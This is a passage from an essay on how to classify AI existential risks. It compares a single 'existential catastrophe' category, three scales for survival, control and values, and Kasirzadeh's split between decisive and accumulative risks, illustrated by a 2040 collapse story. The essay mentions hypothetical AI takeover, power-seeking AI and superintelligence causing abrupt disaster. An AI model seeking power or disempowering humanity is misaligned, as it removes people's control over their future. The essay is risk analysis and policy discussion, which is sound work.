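The simplest replacement is a single broad category, existential catastrophe. A funder could use it without settling who would survive, but it builds in judgements about value. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith needed a separate step, with its own probability, to get from permanent disempowerment to existential catastrophe.

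People also tend to start with the broad term, "existential risk", and then narrow it to extinction. A forum user called Arepo complained about an essay in which Scott Alexander described his priorities as "existential" risk and then, as Arepo read it, directed everyone to work on extinction.

Another option is to describe each outcome on three separate scales: how many people are alive, who is in control, and what values shape the future. A survey could ask for the chance of an AI takeover, then for the chance that everyone dies if one happens. One of the two imaginary researchers above would answer 20% and 25%, and the other 6% and 90%, which would show where they disagree. A law could keep its threshold for deaths and add a duty to report when a vital service can no longer run without AI.

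The scale for values would be much harder to use, since people disagree about what is good and nobody can directly observe whether a machine is happy. Forecasters could start with more factual questions, such as whether an AI civilisation would spend any of its resources on creating conscious beings. Even with all three scales, people would still have to decide whether a future where happy machines replace humanity is better than one where humans live comfortably but the AI civilisation around them has no conscious beings. Three separate scores would also be too complicated for a campaign slogan.

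In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the risks by their causes instead. Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt global disaster, with accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse with no recovery.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts the authorities enough to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.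 The story doesn't require any AI system to seek power, and it can end with no human or machine in charge. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy and the state may keep running very efficiently without people.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. COVID-19 showed this when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, because survivors of a worldwide blackout would still have farmland, books and plenty of scrap metal.

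The distinction is more useful for deciding how to prevent a catastrophe. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and plans for a coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks call for a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system. SB 53's single-incident threshold suits decisive risks but would miss most accumulative ones.

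But we can know the cause of a catastrophe without knowing who survives it. A sudden attack by a superintelligence might kill everyone or no one, and a slow collapse might leave a billion people alive or none. Someone who adopts Kasirzadeh's terms will still need other terms to describe who is alive, who is in control and what the future contains.
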